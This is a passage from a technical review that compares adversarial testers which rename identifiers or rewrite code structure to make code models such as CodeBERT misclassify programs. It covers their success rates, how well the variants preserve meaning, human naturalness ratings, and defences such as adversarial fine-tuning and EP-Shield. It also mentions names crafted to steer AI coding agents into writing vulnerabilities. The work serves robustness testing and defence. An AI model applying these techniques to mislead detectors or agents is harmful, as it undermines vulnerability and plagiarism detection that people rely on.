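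The genetic algorithm has the highest average with every source of names. With token-based names, it gains 4 points over greedy search but uses 6.2 times as many queries. The whole gain comes from GraphCodeBERT, where the genetic algorithm succeeds on 52.88% of programs and greedy search on 40.44%. On CodeBERT and CodeT5, the two differ by less than 0.1 points. Even on CodeBERT, the results vary by task, with the genetic algorithm 7 points better on classification and 13 points worse on vulnerability prediction.

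Wen and colleagues also ran a random search, which succeeded on 26.19% of programs. They print this figure beside the token-based results, but their breakdown by source shows that the search used random names. It should therefore be compared with greedy search using random names, which succeeded on 45.68% (first column of the table). Random search also made only about a seventh as many queries as that greedy search, which may explain some of the gap.

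The query counts are useful only as ratios, because the benchmark must be counting something other than single runs of the model on a variant. Wen and colleagues report an average of 177,469 queries for MHM with a limit of 100 iterations. Du and colleagues counted 1,614 with the same limit and 30 candidate names per iteration.

### Better names or a longer list?

A paper that compared a genetic algorithm using code-based names with a greedy search using token-based names would report a gain of 8.4 points (53.52% against 45.14%). The benchmark also tests the other two combinations of search and names. Changing the names first adds 5.8 points, and then changing the search adds 2.5. In the opposite order, the search adds 4.1 points and the names add 4.2. The names account for at least half of the gain in either order, but the gain has no single correct split because a better search adds less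 when the names are already good.

The comparison with code-based names is also confounded, because their list is three times as long as the token-based one. Wen and colleagues credit the improvement to measuring similarity over the whole program, but a list of 90 token-based names, which the benchmark doesn't include, might have done as well.

Random names are a stronger rival than their appearance suggests. With the genetic algorithm they come within 0.3 points of code-based names, although developers recognised nearly all of them as unnatural. The average conceals large differences between tasks:

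| Task, with the genetic algorithm | Random names | Token-based names | Code-based names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 63.59% | 59.65% | 68.34% |
| Clone detection | 5.64% | 16.82% | 13.46% |
| Classification by problem | 72.54% | 55.99% | 63.72% |
| Vulnerability prediction | 71.12% | 64.66% | 68.57% |

On classification, random names beat code-based ones by 9 points. These models evidently rely on names so heavily that replacing an informative name with gibberish often changes their prediction, so a tester limited to plausible names succeeds less often. On clone detection, random names almost never work. Gibberish removes the evidence in a name without adding any, and the structure of the two programs may still be enough for a clone detector to classify them correctly.

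CodeAttack is the only search that becomes far less effective with random names. This is probably because it limits how much a rename may change the program, which would rule out most random strings before the search could use them.

### The order of the variables

A tester can rank the variables by hiding them, as ALERT does, or by swapping in names from a fixed list, as RNNS does. Either ranking can be static, computed once at the start, or dynamic, recomputed after each rename. Wen and colleagues tested all four combinations and a random order, each with beam search.

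| Order | Token-based names | Code-based names | Relative queries (token-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.88% | 51.40% | 1.17 |
| Hiding, static | 46.10% | 52.32% | 1.00 |
| Swapping, static | 46.55% | 52.48% | 1.05 |
| Hiding, dynamic | 46.67% | 52.87% | 1.25 |
| Swapping, dynamic | 47.39% | 53.44% | 3.68 |

The best order beats a random one by 1.5 points with token-based names and 2.0 with code-based names. ALERT's static ranking gains less than a point, but it saves queries because the search reaches a successful rename sooner. Dipongkor and colleagues had named these importance scores as one reason ALERT fooled models much more often than their GPT-4 renames did. The benchmark makes that explanation less likely.

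Order can matter more in other settings. When Yoo and colleagues attacked the Yelp classifier with the more permissive set of word swaps, the attack succeeded 92.3% of the time when it ranked the words by hiding them and 72.3% when it took them in random order. Their attacks had to keep the altered text similar to the original, so a search that began with unimportant words could use up the permitted change before it reached the important ones. Most searches in the code benchmark, by contrast, can continue until they have renamed every variable.

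### Two searches find different faults

Wen and colleagues also combined searches more simply than ALERT does, by running two independently and counting a success if either found a fault.

| Combination | Token-based names | Code-based names |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, then genetic algorithm (ALERT) | 47.78% | 53.38% |
| MHM and beam | 52.02% | 57.48% |
| CodeAttack and genetic algorithm | 56.70% | 60.19% |
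| Beam and genetic algorithm | 56.10% | 60.59% |
| PWVS and genetic algorithm | 55.97% | 60.73% |
| RNNS and genetic algorithm | 56.17% | 61.41% |

RNNS with the genetic algorithm does best overall, 8.0 points above ALERT's combination when both use the same code-based names, so Wen and colleagues recommend it. (Two of them, Qiang Hu and Yves Le Traon, also co-wrote the RNNS paper.) But pairing the genetic algorithm with any of the other greedy methods works nearly as well, since all four pairings are within 1.3 points of each other.

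Pairs do better because the two searches fail on different programs. Wen and colleagues scored every pair by the share of faults that one search finds and the other misses. For RNNS and the genetic algorithm on vulnerability prediction with token-based names, the score is 0.19 in both directions. They succeed on 62.62% and 64.66% of programs alone, and on 80.77% together. On authorship attribution, the genetic algorithm misses only 3% of the faults, and adding RNNS raises its success rate by 2 points. Greedy search and beam search make a poor pair because the faults they find overlap almost completely.

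The paper misreads MHM's row in the chart, which has the highest scores, as showing that MHM finds the most unique faults. If that were right, MHM would have a higher success rate than greedy search on authorship, but its rate is 15 points lower. The scores make sense only if the row shows what MHM misses. Adding MHM to beam search on authorship gains 1 point.

ALERT's figures in this comparison also look too low. With token-based names, its success rates on authorship and classification match those of greedy search alone to two decimal places. That would mean the genetic stage found no faults on either task, whereas in Yang and colleagues' experiments it raised the success rate on authorship for both models. In an earlier example in the benchmark paper, ALERT reaches 60.47% on classification with CodeBERT, 11 points more than greedy search. Independent searches probably have an advantage,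 because a genetic algorithm that starts from greedy choices can inherit the greedy search's local optimum, but the advantage may be smaller than 8 points.

A pair also gets two query budgets, so a single search with twice as many queries might close some of the gap. Wen and colleagues give no query counts for the combinations, so their results don't rule this out. A tester who uses a pair can save queries by running RNNS first, since it needs about a sixth as many as the genetic algorithm, and then running the genetic algorithm only on the programs where RNNS fails.

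The abstract's largest claimed improvement over ALERT, 22.57 points, is the difference on authorship between RNNS with the genetic algorithm on code-based names (74.64%) and ALERT on token-based names (52.07%). It therefore reflects changes to both the names and the search. Giving ALERT the code-based names accounts for 11.4 points, and changing the search accounts for the other 11.2.

### Do the variants fool other models?

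If variants that fool one model also fool others, a tester can prepare them on their own model and make very few queries to the real target. Wen and colleagues took the variants that had fooled each of the three models and ran them on the other two. The average success rate ranged from 24% to 33%, depending on the search and the names used.

MHM's variants transferred best, at 33%, and Wen and colleagues conclude that MHM finds more general faults. Another explanation is that MHM succeeds mainly on programs that every model easily misclassifies. As a share of all correctly classified programs, all the methods transferred about equally well, at 12% to 15%.

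Some of these transfers may not be prediction faults, because the paper's definition of transfer rate does not require the second model to be right about the original program. On vulnerability prediction, each model misclassifies more than a third of the unmodified functions.

The researchers also tried the authorship variants on ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time. They sampled ten variants for each combination of method and source model, showed it two pieces of code at a time and asked whether the same author had written both. Variants from the genetic algorithm with code-based names misled it 42% of the time on average, compared with 21% for MHM and 7% for ALERT with token-based names.

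Each average covers only 30 variants, so the ranking of methods is uncertain. The results also omit ChatGPT's error rate on unmodified pairs. Without it, 42% is hard to interpret, because a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. The question also differs from the original task, which was to choose among 66 authors.

Newer systems may respond differently to random names. *NameTrap* (2026) tested six AI coding agents with names designed to steer them towards security vulnerabilities. These names worked in 31.1% of cases on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones.

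### The earlier study by Du and colleagues

Before they built BeamAttack, Du and colleagues compared five existing testers on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. The tasks were clone detection, code summarisation and vulnerability detection in Java programs from the OWASP Benchmark, a suite for evaluating security tools. They used up to 4,000 programs for each combination of task and model and made more than 100 million queries in total.

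Two of the testers are new here. ACCENT gives each variable a list of 30 names with similar vectors and picks the most effective one. StyleTransfer applies structural edits, such as changing loops or adding dead code, and tests up to 500 variants of each program.

| Tester | Source of edits | Success rate | Queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random choice of names | 57.83% | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | Random choice of names | 38.77% | 213 |
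| ACCENT | Names with similar vectors | 36.40% | 160 |
| ALERT | Names that fit the context | 20.32% | 1,946 |
| StyleTransfer | Structural edits | 12.12% | 446 |

Unlike Wen and colleagues, Du and colleagues tested complete tools, so the candidate names and the search method vary together. One comparison comes close to separating them. WIR-Random and ALERT both rank variables by hiding them, but ALERT then searches much more extensively, using a genetic algorithm if its first search fails. WIR-Random still succeeds almost twice as often, with about a ninth of the queries. Since its search is simpler, its advantage must come from the names it tries.

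Du and colleagues conclude that higher success generally requires more queries. Their table supports this only weakly, because ALERT makes the most queries but has the second-lowest success rate, and the pattern depends largely on MHM.

The vulnerability results are useful because the models are good at this task. CodeBERT classifies 98.70% of the OWASP programs correctly. ALERT fools it on only 4.23% of them, compared with more than half on Devign. MHM succeeds on 57.12% and StyleTransfer on 21.97%, so the model has weaknesses that ALERT's names don't expose. On clone detection, StyleTransfer's success rate is below 1% for all three models. Du and colleagues suggest this is because the training data already contain clones that differ by this kind of rewriting.

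In both studies, the supply of names has a large effect, and names chosen to fit the context limit what a tester can find. The results for MHM seem to conflict, since it comes first in one study and last in the other with token-based names. The names explain most of this difference, because MHM rises in the benchmark from 38.00% to 45.60%, level with greedy search, when it can use random names.

The two studies also report different results for random names in clone detection. Both used BigCloneBench, but MHM succeeded on 44% to 47% of programs in Du and colleagues' study and on an average of 3.73% in the benchmark with random names. "Random" probably means different things in the two studies. The original MHM draws real names from a vocabulary, while the benchmark generates strings of characters. A real name taken from unrelated code can suggest a different purpose to the model, but a string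 such as `IXSfZ` cannot.

CODA depends on that effect, but neither study includes CODA or takes names from programs of another class. The tester selects the benchmark's code-based names to keep the program's vector close to where it started, which is almost the reverse. In Tian and colleagues' ablations, CODA's search depended heavily on the choice of reference programs. A greedy search or a genetic algorithm can find good names by trial and might gain much less from the same guidance, but neither study tests this.

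## Whether the variants keep their meaning and look natural

A changed prediction is a fault only if the variant behaves like the original and the label does not depend on anything the edit changed. Otherwise, the new prediction may be correct.

### How a harmless edit can change a program

Most rules are safe for most programs and fail only in particular contexts. Renaming seems the safest edit of all, but a new name can collide with an existing one:

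```c
int fee = 3;                      // a global variable

int final_price(int price) {
    int tax = price / 5;
    return price + tax + fee;
}
```

For a price of 100, the function returns 100 + 20 + 3 = 123. If a tester renames `tax` to `fee`, the variant still compiles, but the last line adds the local variable twice and the function returns 140.

CODA prevents this by skipping any name that already occurs in the target input, but it can't check code outside the function. Suppose the last line were `return ADD_FEE(price + tax);`, where `ADD_FEE` is a macro from another file that adds `fee` to its argument. The name `fee` would not occur in the function, so CODA would accept it, and the result would again be 140.

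Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop goes wrong if the body contains a `continue` statement:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {         // original
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    s += a[i];
}

i = 0;                            // variant
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    s += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

If the array holds 3, −1 and 4, the original adds 3 and 4. In the variant, `continue` skips the `i++`, so the loop never gets past −1.

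Splitting an `if`–`else` into two `if` statements is unsafe when the first branch changes its own condition:

```c
if (balance < 0) { balance = 0; }                     // original
else if (balance < 100) { fee = 5; }

if (balance < 0) { balance = 0; }                     // variant
if (!(balance < 0) && balance < 100) { fee = 5; }
```

When the balance is −20, the original code sets it to 0 and doesn't charge the fee. The variant sets the balance to 0, tests it again and then charges the fee. A tester can avoid this change in behavior by storing the result of the first test in a variable before either branch runs.

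Reordering statements changes the code's meaning when one depends on another. If `price` is 5 and `count` is 3, then `total = price * count;` followed by `count = count - 1;` gives a total of 15, but the reverse order gives 10. Strike's filter would reject this swap because both lines mention `count`. But it checks only for apparent dependencies, so it could miss one where the second line changes `count` through a pointer, as in `*p = *p - 1;`.

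An edit can even repair the vulnerability that the model is supposed to find. One of AdvCodeGen's rules multiplies numbers in a comparison by 2.0 and then by 0.5, which appears to change nothing:

```c
if (x + y > limit) return -1;                              // original
if ((x * 2.0 * 0.5) + y > limit * 2.0 * 0.5) return -1;    // variant
```

Suppose the variables are 32-bit unsigned integers, with `x` at 4 billion, `y` at 500 million and `limit` at 1 billion. The sum is too large for 32 bits and wraps around to about 205 million, so the original accepts a size it should reject. The factor 2.0 makes C calculate in floating point, where the sum does not wrap, so the variant correctly rejects the size. A detector that called the original vulnerable and the variant safe would be right about both.

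*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* indicates how common such failures are. The researchers, who built none of the testers described here, found 94 supposedly meaning-preserving transformations in 28 publications. They implemented 39, applied them to Devign functions and read up to 20 of the results for each. They found that 23 of the 39 changed the meaning of the code.

This is the share of rules that fail, and the share of invalid variants could be much lower, since a rule might fail on only a few of the functions it applies to. The researchers may also have introduced some of the errors when they adapted the rules to new data. Even so, a published description of a rule as "semantics-preserving" is weak evidence that its implementation preserves the code's meaning.

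### What compilers and test runs confirm

Tian and colleagues rely on the design of CODA's rules and report no check that its variants compile or run correctly. The papers on the two testers that use a language model report more evidence, perhaps because a language model can fail to follow its instructions.

Duan and colleagues checked Strike's variants in two ways. First, a program compared each variant with the original, checking, for example, that inserted lines change no existing variable. Strike counts an attack as successful only if the variant passes these checks. The pass rate was 99.58% for renaming, 98.72% for dead code and 97.91% for reordering, but only 92.64% for rewritten control structures. The program could not decide on most of the remaining control structures (5.53% of the total).

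For vulnerability detection, they also put each altered function back into its original program and ran it. A vulnerable function had to fail in the same way as before (for example, with the same type of memory error), and a safe function had to finish normally with the same output.

| Target model | Functions attacked | Could be checked | Kept their verdict | Success rate | Confirmed success rate |
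|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1,742 | 88.29% | 98.61% | 98.82% | 97.57% |
| CodeGPT | 1,782 | 88.16% | 98.78% | 98.71% | 97.62% |
| CodeT5 | 1,738 | 87.80% | 98.39% | 97.83% | 96.35% |

The last three columns cover only the functions that could be checked. If every attack on the remaining 12% were invalid, the confirmed success rate across all attacked functions would still be about 85% or 86%. Invalid variants therefore can't explain most of Strike's success, provided the functions came from Juliet.

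Jung and colleagues applied AdvCodeGen's rules to 160 short C++ programs from HumanEval-X, a set of programming exercises. They report that 97.19% of the variants compiled and 91.88% passed their unit tests, which compare a program's output with known answers. The functions AdvCodeGen attacked could not be checked this way because they came from BigVul and Devign, which have no unit tests. The table shows how many HumanEval-X programs still worked after each rewrite.

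| Rewrites applied | Compiled | Passed unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 157 | 147 |
| 3 | 152 | 145 |
| 4 | 153 | 149 |

The compile rate averages all four rows, but the 91.88% for unit tests averages only the last three. Over all four rows, it would be 93.9%. The attacks used up to four rewrites, and 93.1% of the exercises passed after four rewrites.

The number of passing programs rises from 145 to 149 with the fourth rewrite, so at least four programs that had failed worked again. Jung and colleagues suggest that some transformations compensate for each other. If each rewrite started from the previous one, the language model may instead have fixed its own earlier mistakes.

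They also examined the failures by hand. Some renames had introduced ambiguities, and some type changes had altered what the program did. One rule, for example, replaces `char` with `int8_t`. On some processors a `char` holds values from 0 to 255, while an `int8_t` always holds values from −128 to 127, so a stored 200 would become −56.

Auto-SPT, a tool for testing clone detectors, makes validity part of the search. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, had a language model write programs that carry out a transformation, instead of asking it to edit each piece of code. They then ran each candidate transformation T on 1,000 programs with unit tests and scored it by

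R(T) = (1/n) Σ A(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)) · L(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)).

A is 1 if the altered program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and L is the clone detector's distance between the two versions, from 0 to 1. A transformation that produces a distance of 0.9 but breaks half the programs scores 0.45, less than one that produces a distance of 0.6 and breaks none. This approach needs unit tests, which the usual vulnerability datasets lack.

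### What a passed test leaves open

Tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs, and Hooda and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Limited coverage is a particular problem for vulnerabilities, which often appear only on unusual inputs, so a variant that repairs one could still pass every ordinary unit test. Strike's execution test is better suited to vulnerable functions because it checks that the original failure still occurs. However, it can miss a new vulnerability in a function labelled safe if the existing inputs don't trigger it.

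A high similarity score doesn't prove that a variant is equivalent to the original code. Duan and colleagues report that Strike's variants have an average embedding similarity of about 97% to the originals, but changing `<` to `<=` can introduce a vulnerability while leaving nearly all of the text the same. Duan and colleagues had no execution test for clone detection and summarisation, and they acknowledge that similarity and human ratings do not prove equivalence for those tasks.

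A program's behaviour can also change without affecting the label. Asgari and colleagues give the example of type inference, where a model predicts the type of a variable. Replacing one whole number with another changes the program's results, but the variable is still an integer.

Whether a variant keeps its meaning can depend on which defect the label refers to, as a case from *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) shows. The researchers checked 63 transformations in three samples by hand and found 58 equivalent to the original code. The other five changed how the code handles NULL, a pointer to nothing. In the compression library c-blosc2, passing NULL as the name of a compression method crashed the original program, but the altered code switched to a default method.

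The researchers still counted this edit as preserving functionality because only a non-empty file triggers the vulnerability they were studying. That is reasonable if the edit leaves that vulnerability in place. If the label had referred to the NULL crash, the edit would have removed the defect.

### Who wrote the variant?

In authorship attribution, an edit can preserve a program's behaviour but remove the evidence of who wrote it. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* reviews some work that uses such edits to disguise authorship, so the same edit can be used to test a model or to hide the author.

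Whether a changed prediction is a fault depends on what the model is for. Wen and colleagues mention plagiarism detection as one use. If a student copies Alice's program and renames the variables, the right answer is still Alice, so a model that attributes the copy to someone else has failed.

Suppose a model has to identify a program's author by style, and CODA rewrites Alice's program using names and loops from Bob's files. The variant now shows some of Bob's habits, so a human expert who knew both programmers might also choose Bob. That answer would be reasonable given the code, even though Alice wrote the original program.

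CODA's high success rates on this task are therefore best read as measuring how often it disguises a programmer's style. They show that the models can't be relied on to identify someone who wants to hide, but not that the models misidentify the style of the code they receive. People familiar with the programmers' work could be asked to attribute the variants. If they still recognised Alice, the case that the models are at fault would be much stronger.

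### What human raters found

Tian and colleagues compared how natural the variants from CODA, ALERT and CARROT look by showing 450 pairs of programs to four programmers who had not worked on the paper. Each pair was an original and a variant, with the changes highlighted. The programmers rated from 1 to 5 how well the changes suited the surrounding code and how well the new names kept the original meaning. CODA and ALERT both averaged about 4.5, and CARROT averaged 2.94. The dead code that CARROT inserts is a likely reason for its low score.

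Duan and colleagues had 12 people rate 330 pairs for contextual naturalness and, separately, for similarity to the original. The raters did not know which tester had produced each variant. Strike scored well on both, and its similarity ratings were comparable to those of ALERT and BeamAttack, which only rename. CODA scored lower on both. Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.679, just above the 0.667 that researchers often treat as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

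Duan and colleagues suggest that CODA scored poorly because it inserted blocks of code that disturbed the structure and indentation. CODA, as Tian and colleagues describe it, does not insert such blocks, but its software may still produce untidy indentation, which raters would notice.

The two studies also differ in ways that could affect CODA's score. Tian and colleagues' raters saw CODA's output next to that of CARROT, whose dead code may have made CODA look good by comparison. Duan and colleagues compared CODA with renaming tools and with code written by a language model. They also asked about similarity in overall structure, which disadvantages any tool that rewrites loops. Their CODA samples covered only clone detection and vulnerability detection, whereas Tian and colleagues used all five tasks.

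In both studies, the researchers' own tester did well. Hiding the testers' names guards against bias in the ratings, but not in the choice of questions and competitors. The evidence suggests that CODA's code looks more natural than CARROT's, but does not settle whether it looks as natural as ALERT's.

People recognize random names as unnatural much more often than other substitute names. Wen and colleagues asked three developers to rate authorship variants as natural, unnatural or hard to judge, and converted the ratings into a detection rate. Depending on the developer, the rate was 97% to 100% for random strings, 21% to 35% for the benchmark's code-based names, and 6% to 10% for its token-based names, the kind ALERT uses. Code-based names were more successful than token-based ones on this task with every search method, so the more effective of these two kinds also looked less natural. The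 sample was small, with three variants from each search method.

### Does a tester need natural variants?

Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, argue that variants used to test bug-fixing models should look natural. They worried that unnatural tests lead developers to work on failures that rarely happen in practice. Three of the four senior developers they interviewed were unsure what "natural" meant for a code change, so the researchers used the interviews to write explicit criteria. Ten developers then applied these criteria to more than 1,000 transformations.

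The developers judged 58.8% of the transformations natural and 19.3% unnatural. Natural transformations accounted for only 52.4% of the inputs on which the repair models proved unreliable. The choice of transformations also considerably affected how the models compared, so a team that tested with unnatural ones might pick the wrong model. Even natural transformations altered the models' output for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs.

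Human ratings are slow to collect, so Le-Cong and colleagues also tried an automatic measure, which uses a language model to calculate how much less predictable the code becomes after the edit. The measure scored 0.7, meaning it would rank a natural transformation above an unnatural one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That makes it useful for sorting variants but too unreliable to replace human raters.

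Hooda and colleagues take a broader view of which code changes a model should withstand. Real code often goes through tools that shorten names, reformat it or optimise it, and the result may look like nothing a person would write. A clone detector that searches for copied code or malware will have to process such programs. The transformations Hooda and colleagues use include "Cyclic Variable Rotation with Lambda Chaining", which few developers would write by hand.

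Attackers do not always need natural-looking code. Jung and colleagues describe two ways to exploit a vulnerability detector. An attacker could publish a vulnerable snippet and hope that developers copy it, so the code has to look normal to them. Or the attacker could upload a package to a site that scans it automatically, where odd names may not matter if nobody reads the code.

Natural-looking code can mislead people too. One of AdvCodeGen's renaming rules changes `file` to `secure_file`. A reader might find that name normal, even though the file is no more secure than before.

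A wrong answer on a valid but unnatural program is still a mistake by the model, so a variant does not have to look natural to be a valid test. Naturalness matters when a team wants to know how often its model will fail on code that people write. Natural variants are necessary for that but not enough, because a tester searches for the versions most likely to fool the model. If the search finds plausible new names that change the prediction for half of all programs, that does not mean an ordinary rename has a 50% chance of changing it. To estimate that chance, the team would have to sample the changes developers make, without selecting the ones that cause mistakes.

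## Whether retraining on the faults repairs the model

A variant that exposes a fault comes with its correct label, so a team can use it for training as well as testing. In adversarial fine-tuning, the team trains the model further with these variants added to its data, hoping that it will stop relying on the names and structures that misled it. Invalid variants can make the model worse. For example, if an edit removes a vulnerability but the variant keeps its "vulnerable" label, retraining on it teaches the model to classify safe code as vulnerable.

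### How the experiments work

Tian and colleagues retrained all 15 of their models in the same way:

1. They split the test set into two halves.
2. They ran a tester on the first half and kept one variant of each target input. This was the variant that exposed a fault or, if none did, the one that lowered the model's confidence the most.
3. They added these variants to the training data and fine-tuned the model.
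4. They ran the retrained model on fault-exposing variants that CODA, CARROT and ALERT had generated from the second half.

Every tester supplies the same number of training examples, so none benefits from more data. The model must also apply what it learned to programs whose variants it has not trained on.

The last step is a replay test, because it runs the retrained model M′ on the old variants. For each old variant x′ of a program x with label y, a replay test checks whether M′(x′) = y. A fresh attack instead runs the tester again with M′ as its target, looking for any x″ among all the variants of x it can reach such that M′(x″) ≠ y.

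### Replaying old faults

The table shows the share of old faults that the retrained models avoided, averaged over the 15 models.

| Retrained on variants from | CARROT's faults | ALERT's faults | CODA's faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 56.40% | 51.56% | 49.65% |
| ALERT | 46.57% | 58.94% | 58.15% |
| CODA | 62.19% | 65.67% | 73.95% |

Retraining on CODA's variants gave the best protection on average, even against faults found by the other two testers, CARROT and ALERT. CODA's variants came first in 40 of the 45 combinations of model and tester. In the other five, the best variants came from the same tester as the faults (CARROT three times and ALERT twice). Tian and colleagues suggest that variants from one tester resemble each other, which makes them useful training for that tester's faults.

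Retraining on CODA's variants changed each model's accuracy on the ordinary test set by less than one percentage point. But that test set includes the programs the variants were generated from, so it could hide a small loss on unfamiliar code.

The averages also obscure a weak result on vulnerability prediction, where models retrained on CODA's variants avoided only 42% of CODA's faults, compared with 78% to 88% on the other four tasks. The original model was wrong on all of these variants, and the task has two classes, so random guessing would have avoided about half of the faults.

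Even a high score can overstate the repair, because a tester tailors each variant to one model. When Wen and colleagues tried variants on other models, those models avoided at least two-thirds of the faults on average without any adversarial fine-tuning. This is about the same share as the retrained models avoided in Tian and colleagues' experiment, though the comparison is rough because the testers and tasks differ. A better control would be to retrain the same model on ordinary programs alone and count how many old faults disappear, but Tian and colleagues do not report this.

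### Does protection carry over between testers?

Duan and colleagues ran a larger replay test with variants from Strike, CODA, ITGen, BeamAttack and ALERT. They used the same split of the test set and the same rule for choosing training variants. The table shows part of their results, the accuracy of retrained CodeT5 models on clone detection. Each column covers the fault-exposing variants from one tester.

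| Retrained on variants from | Strike | CODA | ITGen | BeamAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 92.24% | 90.85% | 94.20% | 89.13% |
| CODA | 84.95% | 89.79% | 85.63% | 83.71% |
| ITGen | 79.22% | 70.79% | 93.41% | 95.74% |
| BeamAttack | 82.74% | 88.71% | 97.08% | 90.30% |
| ALERT | 77.06% | 69.14% | 89.94% | 91.19% |

Training on Strike's variants protected models most evenly across testers. The models trained on ITGen's and ALERT's variants did well against testers that only rename identifiers, but they were wrong on about 30% of CODA's variants, which also change the code's structure.

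For these CodeT5 models, no older tester's variants gave the best protection against that same tester, although Duan and colleagues write that some do. ITGen's variants protected best against BeamAttack, and BeamAttack's protected best against ITGen. Strike's variants did protect best against Strike, both here and on vulnerability detection. On the latter task, models retrained on Strike's variants correctly classified 68.62% of its fault-exposing variants, compared with 55.36% after training on CODA's and 50.84% after training on ALERT's.

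On code summarisation, retraining on ALERT's variants gave the least protection against ALERT. When the retrained models summarised ALERT's variants, their average BLEU-4 score was 12.93 after training on ALERT's variants, 13.56 after training on BeamAttack's and 13.64 after training on Strike's. All three are well below the score of about 20 on ordinary programs, so much of the damage remained after retraining.

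Retraining can help less against a tester whose variants were not in the training data. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) retrained models on variants from ALERT, BeamAttack, MHM and WIR-Random. On vulnerability detection, the retrained CodeBERT correctly classified 92% of new variants from these four testers, but only 73% of those from RNNS, which was left out of the retraining. The figures were 88% and 66% for CodeGPT, and 88% and 82% for PLBART. All five testers only rename variables, so the models had not become robust to renaming in general.

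### Running the tester again

Wen and colleagues ran both kinds of evaluation on the same retrained models, so their study is the most useful on this question. They also split the test set in half, but trained only on variants that had exposed a fault. The next table, calculated from their results for seven testers that use names like ALERT's, gives success rates averaged over CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5.

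| Task | Before retraining | Fresh attack after retraining | Fall in fresh attack | Fall in replay test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 50.87% | 47.31% | 3.56 points | 24.75 points |
| Clone detection | 16.32% | 9.29% | 7.03 points | 9.99 points |
| Classification by problem | 51.39% | 36.56% | 14.83 points | 43.74 points |
| Vulnerability prediction | 63.19% | 55.20% | 7.99 points | 15.77 points |
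| Average | 45.44% | 37.09% | 8.35 points | 23.56 points |

In the replay test, retraining cut the average success rate from 46% to 23%. When the testers could search again, they still succeeded on 37.09% of programs. The paper presents this as the overall figure after retraining, but it covers only the names that resemble ALERT's. With the benchmark's code-based names, the average after retraining was 40.84%.

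Wen and colleagues describe clone detection as the task most resistant to repair. The attack success rate on clone detection did fall by the fewest points in the replay test, but it could have fallen by only 16. In the fresh attack, it fell by more than two-fifths. Authorship attribution improved least in that test, with a fall of 3.56 points, or about two programs per model.

In a few cases, attacks succeeded more often after retraining. The paper mentions one of these, greedy search on vulnerability prediction, where the success rate rose from 61.19% to 62.43%. Its table also shows a rise for beam search on the same task, from 62.21% to 65.22%, and a small one for MHM on authorship with code-based names. Increases of this size could be chance, since each model correctly classifies fewer than 900 functions in half the Devign test set, but they give no sign that retraining helped.

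The true effect of retraining may be even smaller, because the reported accuracies look too high. They rose by about 11 points on average, including 14 to 18 points on vulnerability prediction, where Tian and colleagues found almost no change. Retraining on variants of a few hundred functions is unlikely to produce such a gain. The accuracy may cover variants as well as ordinary programs, or some of the evaluation programs may have entered the training data. If the training data did include them, the models were tested on familiar code, and both evaluations would overstate the repair.

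### Why the two evaluations disagree

Suppose a tester tries 100 programs and, for 50 of them, finds a variant that the model gets wrong. After retraining, the model is right on 30 of those 50 variants, so by the replay test, retraining removed 60% of the faults. The tester then searches again and finds new variants that the model gets wrong for 20 of those 30 programs. The model also still gets 20 of the old variants wrong, so the tester succeeds on 40 programs in total, and the success rate has fallen only from 50% to 40%.

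Even a short function has far more possible renamings than a tester can try, and retraining adds at most one of them per program. A model that learns that replacing `buffer` with `queue` does not matter may still be misled by `stack`. Wen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a tester can always find names the model has not learned well.

The replay test is still useful for comparing sets of training data, because every retrained model is tested on the same variants. It also matches the threat from an attacker who has old variants and cannot query the new model. Tian and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that CODA's variants are better training data than CARROT's or ALERT's, but they do not show that CODA would find 74% fewer faults in a model retrained on its variants.

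The fresh attack better indicates what an attacker could do with access to the retrained model. But a lower success rate may mean that the faults are gone, or only that this search no longer finds them, since the retrained model's probabilities may guide the search less well. The set of target inputs can also change, because the retrained model gets different programs right.

In *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, Gao and Wang (2023) developed a theoretical basis for adversarial training of code models and found that it substantially improved robustness in practice without stopping attacks entirely. Their own attack was more effective than earlier ones on models both with and without defences.

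### Restoring ordinary names before the prediction

Other defences change the target model's input instead of the model itself. Mu and colleagues' EP-Shield uses a language model with 7 billion parameters to replace odd names with ones that suit the code, and the target model then classifies the cleaned-up version. Mu and colleagues trained EP-Shield on GPT-4's corrections of variants from the four renaming testers.

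In replay tests on CodeBERT, EP-Shield restored the correct prediction for 98.81% of fault-exposing variants on clone detection and 95.93% on vulnerability detection, compared with 89.32% and 92.22% for adversarial fine-tuning. EP-Shield also restored the correct prediction for 99.50% of the variants from RNNS, which it had not seen in training, compared with 73.02% for fine-tuning.

EP-Shield's largest reported advantage over adversarial fine-tuning was on clone detection with CodeGPT, where it scored 98.22% and fine-tuning scored only 20.82%. This gap is less informative because fine-tuning reached about 90% on the same task with both CodeBERT and PLBART, so its low score with CodeGPT may reflect one training run that went badly.

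EP-Shield was weaker on authorship attribution, where it restored 69% to 77% of predictions. This is understandable, since a sensible name may not be the one the author would have chosen. Renaming also does not undo a changed loop or remove dead code. Mu and colleagues do not report a new attack in which the tester queries EP-Shield and the target model together. Such a tester could look for natural names that EP-Shield leaves in place but that still mislead the model.

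### Voting over altered copies

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, do the opposite by making the names less natural. Their defence, ENBECOME, makes 100 copies of each program and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in a random 90% of the names in each copy. The target model classifies every copy, and ENBECOME returns the most common answer. An adversarial variant that depends on an exact combination of names is likely to lose its effect in most copies.

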